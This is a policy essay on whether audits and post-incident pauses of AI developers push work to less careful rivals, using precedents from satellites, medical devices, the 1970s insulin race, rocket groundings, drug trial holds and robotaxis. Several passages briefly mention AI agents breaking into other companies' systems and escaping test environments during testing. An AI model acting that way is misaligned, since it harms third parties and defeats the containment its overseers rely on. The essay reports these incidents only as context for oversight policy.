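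According to an estimate that The Economist repeated in 2008, American companies' share of commercial satellite manufacturing averaged 83 per cent before the rule began and then fell to 50 per cent. This is the weakest evidence of the five because there is no comparison group. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, the telecoms boom ended soon after the rule began, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. The rule may have caused most of the 33-point fall or much less.

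Designing satellites to avoid the rule was also harder than expected. In 2013, Thales Alenia said an American supplier had wrongly described some components as unrestricted, and gave up the product line. The United States moved most commercial satellites off the weapons list the following year, after 15 years in which foreign customers had a reason to buy elsewhere.

The satellite rule restricted sales to foreigners but didn't require anyone to check satellites for faults. It is therefore better evidence about export controls on AI chips, or about refusing to sell models abroad, than about audits. An audit doesn't usually give foreign customers a lasting reason to avoid the audited product, and a good result might attract them.

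### Medical devices that reached Europe first

The rules for medical devices resemble a check before an AI model's release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of high-risk devices to show that the devices are safe and effective. In the 2000s, European rules mainly required evidence that a device was safe and performed as its maker intended, which private organisations checked. Hwang and colleagues (2016), in the medical journal BMJ, studied new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe. Of the 206 that were also approved in the US, 63 per cent were approved in Europe first.

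Devices that Europe approved first later had safety alerts and recalls at almost three times the rate of those that America approved first. This supports the critics' concern about where displaced work goes, but makers chose where to apply first and may have taken their riskier devices to Europe. The shift was also limited, because many companies developed their devices in the United States, sold them in Europe and then applied for American approval, so Americans waited longer but the industry didn't leave.

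In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of high-risk medical device spent 34 per cent longer, or 7.2 months, in the approval process than the companies that followed. This implies about 28 months for the first company and 21 for a follower. Stern puts the cost of the delay at 7 per cent or more of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they could less easily afford the delay.

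Technical novelty explained little of the difference, but approval was much faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Companies choose whether to go first, so pioneers may differ from followers in unmeasured ways. Still, the finding about guidelines suggests that examiners were slow largely because they hadn't yet decided what evidence to ask for.

The same thing could happen in AI, where the leading company would usually be the first to bring examiners a new kind of capability. Suppose an audit delays the leader by four weeks, 34 per cent longer than it delays a follower. The follower would then wait about three weeks, so the leader would lose about a week of its lead with each new type of model. It would lose the full four weeks to a rival that skipped the audit.

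### What made displacement large or small

Four factors explain most of the differences between these cases: how easily the work can move, how much the rule costs compared with other costs, whether those who avoid the rule can still reach the same customers, and whether outsiders have the skill to do the work.

| Case | Ease of moving | Burden of the rule | Access to the same customers | Skill of outsiders | Displacement |
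|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, between nearby counties | Fairly easy for new plants | About 1% of turnover in the dirtiest industries | Full | High, often the same companies | Large |
| Factories, between countries | Hard | Usually small | Usually good | Varied | Small, except in a few industries |
| Mortgages | Very easy | Large for some banks | Full, with the same federal backing | High | Large and lasting |
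| Stem-cell research | Moderate | Loss of the main public funder | Not relevant | High in several countries | Large at first, then smaller |
| Satellites | Slow | Licences, delays and lost launch options | Good outside the United States | High in Europe | Probably large, but uncertain |
| Medical devices | Easy for a first sale, harder for research | Long delays | Europe at once, America after approval | High, often the same companies | Large for first sales only |

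A small regulatory cost can move a lot of work when the alternatives are nearly identical, so cost alone is a poor guide to how much will move. Clean-air rules cost the dirtiest industries about 1 per cent of their turnover, but strongly affected where companies built new plants when a nearby county offered everything else they needed. The same kind of cost hardly affected trade between countries.

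Whether regulated work stays away also depends on whether companies can reach the same customers without meeting the rules. Foreign and American device makers need the same FDA approval to sell in the United States, so a company that starts in Europe only postpones the American check. Non-bank lenders never had to meet the banks' capital rules, even though the government backed many of their loans, so they had much less reason to return to the regulated sector.

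### How the conditions apply to AI

Conditions favour displacement among the leading American AI companies. A software company that uses one developer's models can often switch to another's within days. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same market, and each has the skill to serve the others' customers. If one of them delays a release by months and the others don't, it should expect to lose business to them, much as a county with strict air-quality rules loses new factories to the next county. A rule covering all American developers would remove most of this effect, since customers would have no unaudited American company to switch to.

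Moving the work abroad is harder. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and most of the new ones have gone to the United States. Companies that have paid for American data centres can't easily move them, just as steelmakers couldn't easily move their furnaces, and a few weeks' delay is unlikely to make them try. The greater risk is that Chinese developers, who already have the skill, narrow the gap without any work moving to China.

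Money is a minor part of the burden of a short forensic pause. OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation was cheap for a company that spends billions on computing. Permanent monitoring like OpenAI's costs much more, and takes a far larger share of the budget than clean-air rules took from most factories. Delay is still likely to matter most. A 28-month approval process, which is normal for a pioneering medical device, would be several times longer than any current estimate of the American lead over China.

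A government could limit displacement by requiring every model sold in its country to pass an audit, wherever the developer is based. This should work fairly well for models sold as online services, because a developer that moved abroad to avoid the audit would lose that market. It would do much less about open-weight models, and it wouldn't stop a foreign developer from using an unaudited model for its own research. Critics most want careful developers to be the ones building more capable models, and a company can build those without selling anything.

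A more basic limit is that these precedents can show how much work is likely to move, but not whether a small shift could be permanent. A county that loses a factory can attract another, and American stem-cell research recovered once scientists found new funding. But if AI greatly speeds up its own development, a developer that takes the lead at the right moment might be impossible to catch, and none of the five fields had anything similar.

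### The claim that oversight barely slows anyone

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that countries give up safety rules to win the AI race and all end up less secure. In his view, the case for giving up the rules depends on three beliefs: that a lead will last, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He calls the second the "Low Drag Assumption", a confusing name for the belief that oversight causes a lot of drag. Abiri goes further than most defenders of audits because he thinks that this belief is wrong and that good rules often speed companies up.

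Abiri's evidence comes from several industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut approval times by 40 per cent. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months after reforms in 2012, as the agency introduced fees, fixed deadlines and special routes for some drugs. IBM reports that common standards for recording where data came from cut by 58 per cent the time it needed to clear outside data for use in AI. He also credits California's zero-emission rules with helping to create Tesla.

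These examples support the more modest claim that a well-run check causes less delay than a badly run one. The sandbox was faster than the regulator's usual process, and the new drug reviews were faster than the old ones, but neither comparison shows that a company with a check moves faster than a company without one. A 9.9-month review would also use up the whole American lead over China, even if that lead is at the top of the AI Futures Project's range. IBM's figure is for clearing data, which is very different from investigating why an AI agent attacked another company.

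Abiri also relies on the Porter hypothesis, which in its strong form holds that good environmental rules lead companies to innovate so much that they more than recover the cost of complying. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found little support for it. Environmental rules do encourage companies to develop cleaner technology, which recovers part of the cost, but they found no evidence that this makes regulated companies more competitive. In counties with strict clean-air rules, polluting plants' productivity fell by 4.8 per cent compared with plants under weaker rules. Nearly all of that fall came in the first year, so the companies seem to have lost productivity once, while adapting, and then resumed their normal growth.

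Abiri concedes that bad rules slow companies down. He cites research that found the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In a survey of small banks, 90 per cent reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgage. Much of that business could go to non-bank lenders, which have grown.

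Abiri's most useful example for the American debate is China, which since 2023 has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed one. Such a long delay weakens Abiri's claim that oversight imposes little burden, but the case also weakens the critics' assumption that Chinese developers face no checks. If both countries' rules delay their developers by the same amount, the lead between them stays the same. The Chinese process has since become quicker for many companies, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The process applies to services offered to the public, so it may not slow companies' private research.

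The belief that a lead will last is easier to challenge. Abiri notes that on one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If rivals will catch up within months anyway, a country gains little lasting security by skipping its checks. A critic can answer that a short lead makes each week of delay matter more, and that a lead of a few months could still be decisive if it came just as AI began to improve itself. That answer has some force as a reason to avoid long delays near that point, but it is a much weaker reason to skip an eleven-day investigation now.

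## The race to make human insulin under containment rules

In the late 1970s, three American teams competed to make human insulin in bacteria. They worked under different safety rules, and the team with the fewest restrictions won. This race looks much closer to what critics of AI audits fear than a factory moving to the next county does, because the teams were pursuing the same result.

Diabetics then depended on insulin from cattle and pigs. Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, was a possible new source. Scientists would join the insulin gene to a carrier, a small piece of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and put both into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. If the bacteria could use the gene, they would make insulin.

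### The moratorium and the guidelines

In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in small laboratory animals. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that one of Mertz's teachers feared the bacteria would spread a cancer gene among people, and she dropped the experiment. In July 1974, a committee led by her supervisor, Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance genes that their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to carrier DNA.

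The following February, 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what should happen next. They agreed that most of the work could proceed if the precautions matched the likely hazard, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, an NIH committee adopted their draft as interim rules the day the meeting ended. Cook-Deegan knows of no violations of the voluntary moratorium, which had lasted about seven months.

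The moratorium applied to all laboratories, so none fell behind by obeying it. But they still competed in other ways. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing on behalf of two scientists who had signed the call for a moratorium. Researchers also improved methods that the moratorium didn't cover, including ways to read DNA and build genes from chemicals.

NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that every experiment with *E. coli* needed both physical and biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated, specially built facility. The biological levels, EK1 to EK3, depended on how unlikely the bacteria and the DNA carrier were to survive or spread outside the laboratory. For the two higher levels, NIH's director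 had to certify each combination of bacterium and carrier.

Experiments with a mixture of rat genes required P3 and EK2. Human genes fell under the stricter rules for primates, because they might function in people or come with viruses that infect people. Those rules allowed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, but no EK3 system existed yet, so scientists needed a P4 laboratory.

The required containment level also depended on how well scientists knew what they were inserting. They could drop one level if they purified the DNA to 99 per cent and showed that it contained no harmful genes. A gene built from chemicals was even more predictable, because it contained only the sequence its makers had chosen. The economist Scott Stern writes in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995) that the guidelines didn't cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so scientists who used it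 needed only minimal precautions.

| Team and goal | Source of the gene | Main requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco (UCSF): rat gene | Copied from rat RNA | P3 and a certified carrier | Gene in bacteria by March 1977 |
| Harvard: rat insulin | Copied from rat RNA | P3 and a certified carrier | Insulin by July 1978 |
| Harvard: human insulin | Copied from human RNA | P4 | Failed in England, 1978 |
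| UCSF: human insulin | Natural human DNA | P4 | Failed in France, 1978 |
| Genentech and City of Hope: human insulin | Synthetic DNA | Minimal precautions | Insulin on 24 August 1978 |

The guidelines applied only to NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. Several other government agencies soon adopted them for their own grants, but private companies followed them voluntarily.

### The uncertified carrier

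The UCSF team, led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman, first wanted to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. NIH had already certified two suitable carriers, but the team was waiting for a better one. In mid-January 1977, NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, a carrier designed by Herbert Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, heard the news by telephone and started work. He apparently didn't know that NIH's director still had to certify the carrier.

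The laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but carried on. By 2 March, Ullrich had confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. Rutter informally told NIH's deputy director about the mistake, and later testified that they had decided against a formal report. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March.

NIH certified another carrier, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later, the team submitted a paper that described the experiment as done with pMB9. Rutter and Goodman announced their success in May without mentioning the breach, which the journal *Science* revealed in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how UCSF had worked so much faster than a Harvard group.

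In a patent case against the drug company Eli Lilly, a federal trial court found in December 1995 that the published data had really come from pBR322. The evidence included testimony from Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival team at Harvard, but Ullrich also agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The university appealed, and several facts were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote.

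If the court was right, using pBR322 early saved the team about three months, the time from mid-January until NIH certified pMB9. The head start probably didn't change who came first. According to Stern, Harvard's attempt relied at first on a graduate student who had no insulin gene to work with, and Gilbert didn't replace him until the end of 1977.

The breach supports part of the critics' case, because a team that ignored a check got ahead and the university and NIH investigations ended without further action. But tests completed in May 1977 showed that the team's carrier, pBR322, was one of the safest available, and NIH certified it in July. Cook-Deegan considers it safer than pMB9, the certified carrier that replaced it. Ullrich had started before anyone had those results, however, so the good outcome doesn't show that skipping the check was wise.

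### Two failed trips to Europe

By July 1978, Gilbert's team had made bacteria produce rat insulin and wanted to repeat the experiment with the human gene, which required a P4 laboratory. Few existed, and most belonged to the military. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, paid for a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Ullrich went to a laboratory in France that belonged to Eli Lilly, UCSF's new sponsor. Stern notes that both university teams sought company money partly to gain access to such laboratories.

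This work moved from the United States, but not to careless laboratories. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed Harvard's trip to Britain's less stringent regulations. Singer had found the two countries' rules broadly similar, though Britain's were somewhat stricter at the lower levels of physical containment and apparently looser at the highest. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls that staff at Porton Down could sterilise the entire laboratory if an alarm went off.

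Both trips failed at least partly because of contamination. Dried rat DNA on the Harvard team's equipment had apparently mixed with the team's human material before the experiments in England, so the scientists ended up with the rat gene again. They discovered this only after doing much of the work, when they had too little time left to start over. Ullrich's material became contaminated on the way to France.

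Contamination can ruin an experiment anywhere, and two cases are too few to show that travel caused it. But a team working at home could have prepared new material and tried again. The Harvard team couldn't, because it had only one month in a borrowed laboratory. The rule could therefore delay a team for longer than the precautions took.

### How Genentech won

Boyer had founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, before the guidelines came out. The company hired chemists at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, to build genes. An earlier synthetic gene had taken 24 researchers nine years, but Keiichi Itakura at City of Hope had cut the time to weeks.

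The partners first practised on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, and had bacteria producing it by August 1977. Insulin was harder because it has two chains. The team built a gene for each chain, grew the chains in separate bacteria, then purified and joined them. The team succeeded on 24 August 1978. *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*, a history of another early biotechnology drug, dates Genentech's announcement to 6 September, and The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978), written that November, also places it in September.

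### How much the rules decided

Yi argues that the result might have been different without Asilomar. Boyer didn't want to work in a P4 laboratory, and synthetic genes let him avoid one. Arthur Riggs, who worked with Itakura, recalled that the controversy over gene splicing "actually influenced a change in the plan". Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* also says legal restrictions hampered the Harvard team.

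Stern gives more weight to what each team wanted. The university scientists copied natural genes to learn how cells control genes, which they couldn't learn from a synthetic gene. Much of that work didn't require human DNA, so they had good reasons to keep using rat genes. Genentech needed a product to stay in business. When its managers thought the final stage was going too slowly, they sent two of its scientists to City of Hope and told them not to come back until it was done.

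Boyer had reasons other than regulation to work with Riggs and Itakura. He had collaborated with them on an earlier synthetic gene, and they had their own plan for making somatostatin. NIH had rejected their request to fund it, so Genentech's money mattered too.

Judging by the dates, the P4 rule probably wasn't why Harvard lost the final stage of the race. Harvard announced its rat insulin in July, and Genentech had human insulin by 24 August. Even with a suitable laboratory at home, Gilbert's team would have had only weeks to repeat an experiment that had taken about six months with rat DNA. The team also had no reliable way to extract the insulin or produce it in large amounts. UCSF was still experimenting with rat genes that summer.

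The rules probably had more influence earlier, by making synthetic genes more attractive to Genentech and human genes less attractive to the universities. Nobody can say how much of Genentech's lead came from this. The company had been working towards human insulin for about a year and a half, with suitable chemists and a single goal, so it might well have won even if everyone had faced the same rules.

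Genentech also wasn't necessarily the less careful developer. It took fewer precautions, but its DNA was much less likely to include the unknown genes and viruses that the strictest rules were meant to contain. These histories offer no evidence that its work was more dangerous than Harvard's. According to Cook-Deegan, the supposed hazards of gene splicing in general have not proved substantial. NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978.

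### The Cambridge moratorium

Harvard had also faced a local restriction. In 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop gene splicing at the university, warning that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of a laboratory. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to suspend P3 research while an eight-member citizens' board studied the risks. In February 1977, the city council let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's.

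Cloning rat genes required a P3 laboratory, so the moratorium kept Gilbert's team from doing it in Cambridge just as UCSF was starting with pBR322. The moratorium may explain some of Harvard's delay, but it can't explain most of the delay, because Harvard took more than a year after the moratorium ended to make rat insulin.

Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and Biogen made its headquarters there, so a moratorium of some months didn't drive the industry away for good. But Harvard and MIT gave companies a strong reason to settle nearby, and a city without such universities might have recovered less easily. Cambridge also lifted its moratorium while the industry was still small.

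### Where the parallel with AI fails

Which team won the insulin race mattered little to public safety because all three were trying to make the same medicine, but the system that wins an AI race may itself be dangerous. AI's hazards are also less speculative than those of gene splicing were in 1976, because AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems during testing.

The losers of the insulin race also had time to recover. Gilbert shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his method of reading DNA, and Biogen signed an insulin research contract with the Danish manufacturer Novo in 1981. Genentech's insulin didn't help it invent the next drug, so winning didn't give it the kind of self-reinforcing lead possible in AI.

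Synthetic DNA, which let Genentech reach the same goal while removing much of the reason for the strictest rules, has no clear counterpart in AI. An AI company that skips an audit usually trains the same kind of model as its audited rival, in much the same way, so its model can have the same faults. AI rules could still push companies towards methods that the rules don't cover. For example, if a rule applied only to very large pretraining runs, a company might put more of its computing power into reinforcement learning, which would not necessarily make the model safer.

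## Checking what happened to developers stopped after accidents

The insulin teams worked under rules that scientists had written before any accident happened, whereas a forensic pause begins with an incident. Its closest counterparts are the stops that follow rocket failures, illnesses in drug trials and crashes of driverless cars. Some lasted two days and others more than a year.

### The Falcon 9 groundings

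SpaceX's Falcon 9 flies more often than any other rocket. In 2024 it stopped flying three times after mishaps, under the supervision of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American commercial launches.

On 11 July a Falcon 9 upper stage failed to restart in space, and 20 of SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites fell back into the atmosphere. *Falcon 9 Returns to Flight in Record Time* (2024) explains that a loose clamp had let a pressure-sensor line vibrate until it cracked and leaked liquid oxygen. SpaceX had added the line at one customer's request and left it in the design. Engineers removed it, tested the change under FAA oversight and launched again on 27 July. After finding that the failure had not endangered the public, the FAA allowed flights to resume "while the overall investigation remains open", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Falcon 9 Rocket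 Cleared for Return to Space, FAA says* (2024).

The second stop lasted two days. A booster burned during an attempted landing on a ship on 28 August, SpaceX filed its report the next day, and the FAA approved new flights the day after that, according to *FAA Gives SpaceX the OK to Launch Just 1 Falcon 9* (2024).

The third grounding began on 28 September, when an upper stage that had just carried astronauts came down outside its planned zone in the Pacific. *FAA Approves Falcon 9 Return to Flight* (2024) reports that SpaceX voluntarily suspended flights and the FAA then required an investigation. On 6 October the FAA made an exception for a European asteroid probe because, SpaceNews explains, the upper stage launching it would not return to Earth and so couldn't repeat the fault. The FAA lifted the rest of the grounding on 11 October after accepting SpaceX's findings and repairs, which neither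 of them described publicly. *FAA approves SpaceX Falcon 9 return to flight after mishap probe* (Shepardson, 2024) adds that the FAA closed the July and August investigations the same day. By then the Falcon 9 had been in service for most of the eleven weeks since its July return.

The three stops add up to about 30 days. The July failure came on the 71st Falcon launch of the year, a rate of about 2.6 launches a week. *SpaceX shatters its rocket launch record yet again* (2025) gives 134 launches for all of 2024, which leaves 63 for the rest of the year, or 2.5 a week, even though the rocket was grounded for about a sixth of that time. SpaceX was therefore launching faster between stops than it had before July, and at that pace it could have made about 13 more launches in 30 days. It had hoped for as many as 150 launches in 2024, so the groundings could account for most of the shortfall.

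The stops had no visible effect on SpaceX's position. Its share of world launches, calculated from the totals in Space4Peace's *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025*, was 43 per cent in 2023 and 52 per cent in 2024. In 2025 it was nearly 51 per cent, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026). About two thirds of SpaceX's 2024 launches carried its own Starlink satellites, and it was unlikely to move that business to a competitor.

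### Why the groundings were short

SpaceX said it found the cause quickly because it had many launches to learn from and kept its rockets as alike as possible. The rules also helped. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023) reviewed 50 mishaps in 433 commercial flights since 2000. The FAA was in charge of 49 of the investigations, and each time it let the launch company investigate itself under FAA oversight. Officials told GAO that FAA-run investigations would take 10 to 20 times longer, because the agency would have to learn each company's design. If that estimate is right, a three-month investigation would take two and a half to five years.

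A company normally has to fix the cause before it flies again. But since 2020, it has been able to resume before anyone has found the cause if it shows, among other things, that the failure didn't involve a system essential to public safety. The FAA had used this procedure four times by March 2023.

The investigations may have become less thorough. GAO found that some company reports identified what had broken but not why. In one, the company blamed a structural failure without asking what had caused it. The FAA hired an outside research centre, the Aerospace Corporation, to review some of the investigations, and it found wider problems that the companies' reports had left out, including faults in one company's basic development processes. NASA's two independent investigations also reached broader conclusions than the companies had. By September 2025 the FAA had evaluated and revised its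 process, but GAO was still waiting for it to specify when a company may lead its own investigation.

The three different Falcon 9 faults in under three months could have shared a cause of this wider kind, or been a coincidence in a very busy year. We can't tell which from the short groundings.

The early restart would also be hard to copy in AI. The FAA considers only whether a failure endangered people outside the company, so a rocket that loses its satellites over an empty ocean passes the test. When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, the containment itself has failed, so the developer can't treat safety as settled while it investigates. The exception for the asteroid probe is easier to copy because it allowed a single launch that couldn't repeat the accident, much as OpenAI cleared its halted research runs one by one.

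### Two challengers on the ground

SpaceX's American competitors had a much harder time in 2026. In February, United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, lost a nozzle from one of its Vulcan rocket's boosters. A similar nozzle had failed on Vulcan's second flight, and ULA thought it had solved the problem. The rocket delivered its cargo both times. The Space Force, one of ULA's most important customers, stopped using Vulcan for military satellites while it investigated with ULA and the booster's maker, Northrop Grumman. Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026) reports that the repair was an improved nozzle, which ULA planned to validate on the next flight.

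That flight came on 15 November, after nine months. The boosters seemed to work, but the rocket failed ten minutes after launch and lost 40 satellites for Amazon's internet service. Smith (2026), in *Vulcan’s Return-to-Flight Fails*, calls it the first total failure in ULA's history. Early evidence points to a poor fuel supply to the main engines, so the long investigation of one fault did not prevent another.

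By October the Space Force had moved six launches to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). It planned to give ULA some of SpaceX's later missions in return, so that each company's total would stay the same. A customer that wants more than one supplier can protect a stopped company from some of the loss, although the second failure may disrupt this plan.

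The third American supplier, Blue Origin, couldn't step in. Its New Glenn rocket blew up on the pad on 28 May because of an engine's oxygen valve, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). The company hoped to fly again in January, more than seven months later.

*ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) cites a forecast, made before Vulcan's November failure, that the world will be about 150 medium and heavy launches short through 2030. Even established rocket makers have typically flown their new rockets two to four years late, and new companies average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years. Amazon has booked 38 Vulcan launches and would struggle to replace them all. ULA may keep its customers more because of the shortage than because of anything it shows its investigators.

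Vulcan had flown only four times in two years when its second nozzle failed, so its engineers had far less data than SpaceX's. A new rocket is also more likely to fail, so a challenger can expect to spend longer stopped than an established leader. But the six military launches went to a rocket with a much better record, whereas critics of AI audits fear that less careful developers will benefit.

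### The Shuttle and Ariane

The Space Shuttle is the best-known case of a leader losing its market. In the early 1980s the United States planned to launch nearly everything on the Shuttle, including other countries' commercial satellites, and had begun to close the production lines for its older rockets. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven crew members. NASA grounded the fleet for 32 months. A presidential commission found that cold weather had stiffened a seal in a booster joint, and that NASA had kept flying despite seal damage on earlier flights. The agency redesigned and test-fired the boosters, changed how it managed safety, and flew again on 29 September 1988.

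The commercial customers didn't come back, and many went to Europe's Ariane rocket. Its operator, Arianespace, launched about half the world's commercial satellites in the 1990s.

The length of the grounding explains only part of this. Ariane had its own failure on 31 May 1986 and didn't fly again until September 1987, so it was grounded for almost half as long as the Shuttle. It kept its customers anyway because its operator planned to return to the commercial market, while President Reagan took nearly all commercial satellites off the Shuttle in August 1986. He had concluded that a crewed spacecraft shouldn't do such work. After that, even a quick repair would not have brought the customers back. American companies had to revive older rockets, and the first launch under a US commercial licence didn't take place until 1989. Ariane had also been winning contracts before the Shuttle accident,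 so it would probably have taken some of the Shuttle's business anyway.

### Clinical holds on drug trials

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one in progress. A company must apply to the FDA before it tests a new drug in people, and it may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. Many holds are therefore checks made before a trial starts. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre placed about 9 per cent of new applications on hold. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) lists common reasons, such as missing safety data, doubts about the product's quality or a poorly justified starting dose.

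Clinical holds imposed after a participant falls ill are closer to a forensic pause. In January 2026, for instance, the FDA stopped work on two of Regenxbio's gene therapies after one trial participant developed a brain tumour. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* notes that the agency was close to its deadline for deciding whether to approve one of the therapies.

To end a hold, the company has to respond to every problem the FDA listed, and the agency then has 30 days to reply. If all the trials under an application stay on hold for a year or more, the FDA may declare the application inactive. The investment bank Cowen found that share prices fall further on the day of a hold than they rise on the day the FDA lifts it, and that companies on hold do worse than the biotechnology market. Some of that loss probably reflects what investors have learned about the drug rather than the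 delay.

A drug can still reach the market after a hold of a few months. The FDA put two gene therapies for sickle-cell disease, one from bluebird bio and one from Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, on hold for about four months each. The Vertex hold came in 2018, before the American trial began, and bluebird's came in 2021, after a participant developed leukaemia. The FDA approved both therapies on 8 December 2023. Bluebird had started years earlier and lost that lead, but it had already postponed its application by about a year over manufacturing questions before the hold began. Its therapy cost more than its rival's and carried a warning about blood cancer. In 2025 investment firms bought the struggling company for a small fraction of its peak value.

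A new drug typically takes eight or nine years from its first human test to approval, so four months is about 4 per cent of that time. A more useful comparison for AI is the contest to make a Covid-19 vaccine, in which a few weeks mattered. AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide on 6 September 2020 after a British participant developed a neurological illness. British regulators let the company resume after six days, while the FDA took 47 days to let the American trial restart. Neither regulator found that the vaccine had caused the illness.

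AstraZeneca announced the American trial's results on 22 March 2021. Without the 47-day hold, it might have done so in early February. Pfizer and Moderna already had American authorisation in December, so AstraZeneca would not have been first, but it might well have been third. Johnson & Johnson, whose own trial had stopped for 11 days in October, received authorisation on 27 February, and AstraZeneca never did. By the time its results came out, the United States needed another vaccine less, and AstraZeneca had also drawn criticism for how it presented its data.

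In April 2021 American officials recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of rare but dangerous blood clots. The pause lasted ten days, nearly the same length as the earlier pause in the company's trial. Use resumed with a warning, but demand never recovered. Unlike the trial's pause, which was a false alarm, this one revealed a real hazard, and people could easily choose two other vaccines.

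### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with employees behind the wheel. It refused to apply for California's testing permit, which cost $150 and required companies to report crashes and how often a human had to take over. California cancelled the cars' registrations within a week. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the state did not require such reports.

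One of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the employee in the car had been watching a video on a phone. They blamed Uber's weak safety culture and criticised Arizona's lack of oversight.

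Uber stopped all its road tests, and Arizona then suspended its permission. The company returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December, nine months later. Pennsylvania's transport department had reviewed Uber's new precautions, which included two employees in each car, automatic emergency braking and low speeds. Investors still put $1 billion into the driverless unit in 2019, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. But the unit was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and in December 2020 Uber handed it to a start-up, Aurora, in exchange for shares.

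Uber's move to Arizona is a clear example of a developer moving somewhere with fewer checks, and the outcome was as bad as critics of uneven rules would expect. But the move didn't help Uber win. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, tested under the same light rules in nearby suburbs and was far ahead before the crash. Uber's cars in Arizona were then struggling to drive 13 miles without human help, according to company documents that *The New York Times* obtained, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles between interventions in California. The two companies counted interventions differently, but that doesn't explain a roughly 400-fold gap.

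Toyota and Nvidia responded to Uber's stop by pausing their own road tests. Waymo, another rival, carried on, and nine days after the crash it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), is a better example of a strong competitor that lost its place. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and their services were similar in size. On 2 October a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash.

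Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. It updated their software, replaced its leaders and returned to some cities with human drivers, but never restarted its driverless service. In December 2024, nearly 14 months after Cruise lost the permits, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Waymo had grown from about 10,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2023 to more than 150,000 by the autumn of 2024.

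In February 2026, Waymo passed 400,000 paid rides a week across six American metropolitan areas, and investors valued it at $126 billion. Its American rivals were far smaller. Tesla had just begun carrying some passengers in Austin without an employee in the car, and Amazon's Zoox was offering free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Baidu, whose service was the closest in size, had reported 250,000 driverless rides a week the previous autumn, mainly in Chinese cities, where Waymo doesn't operate.

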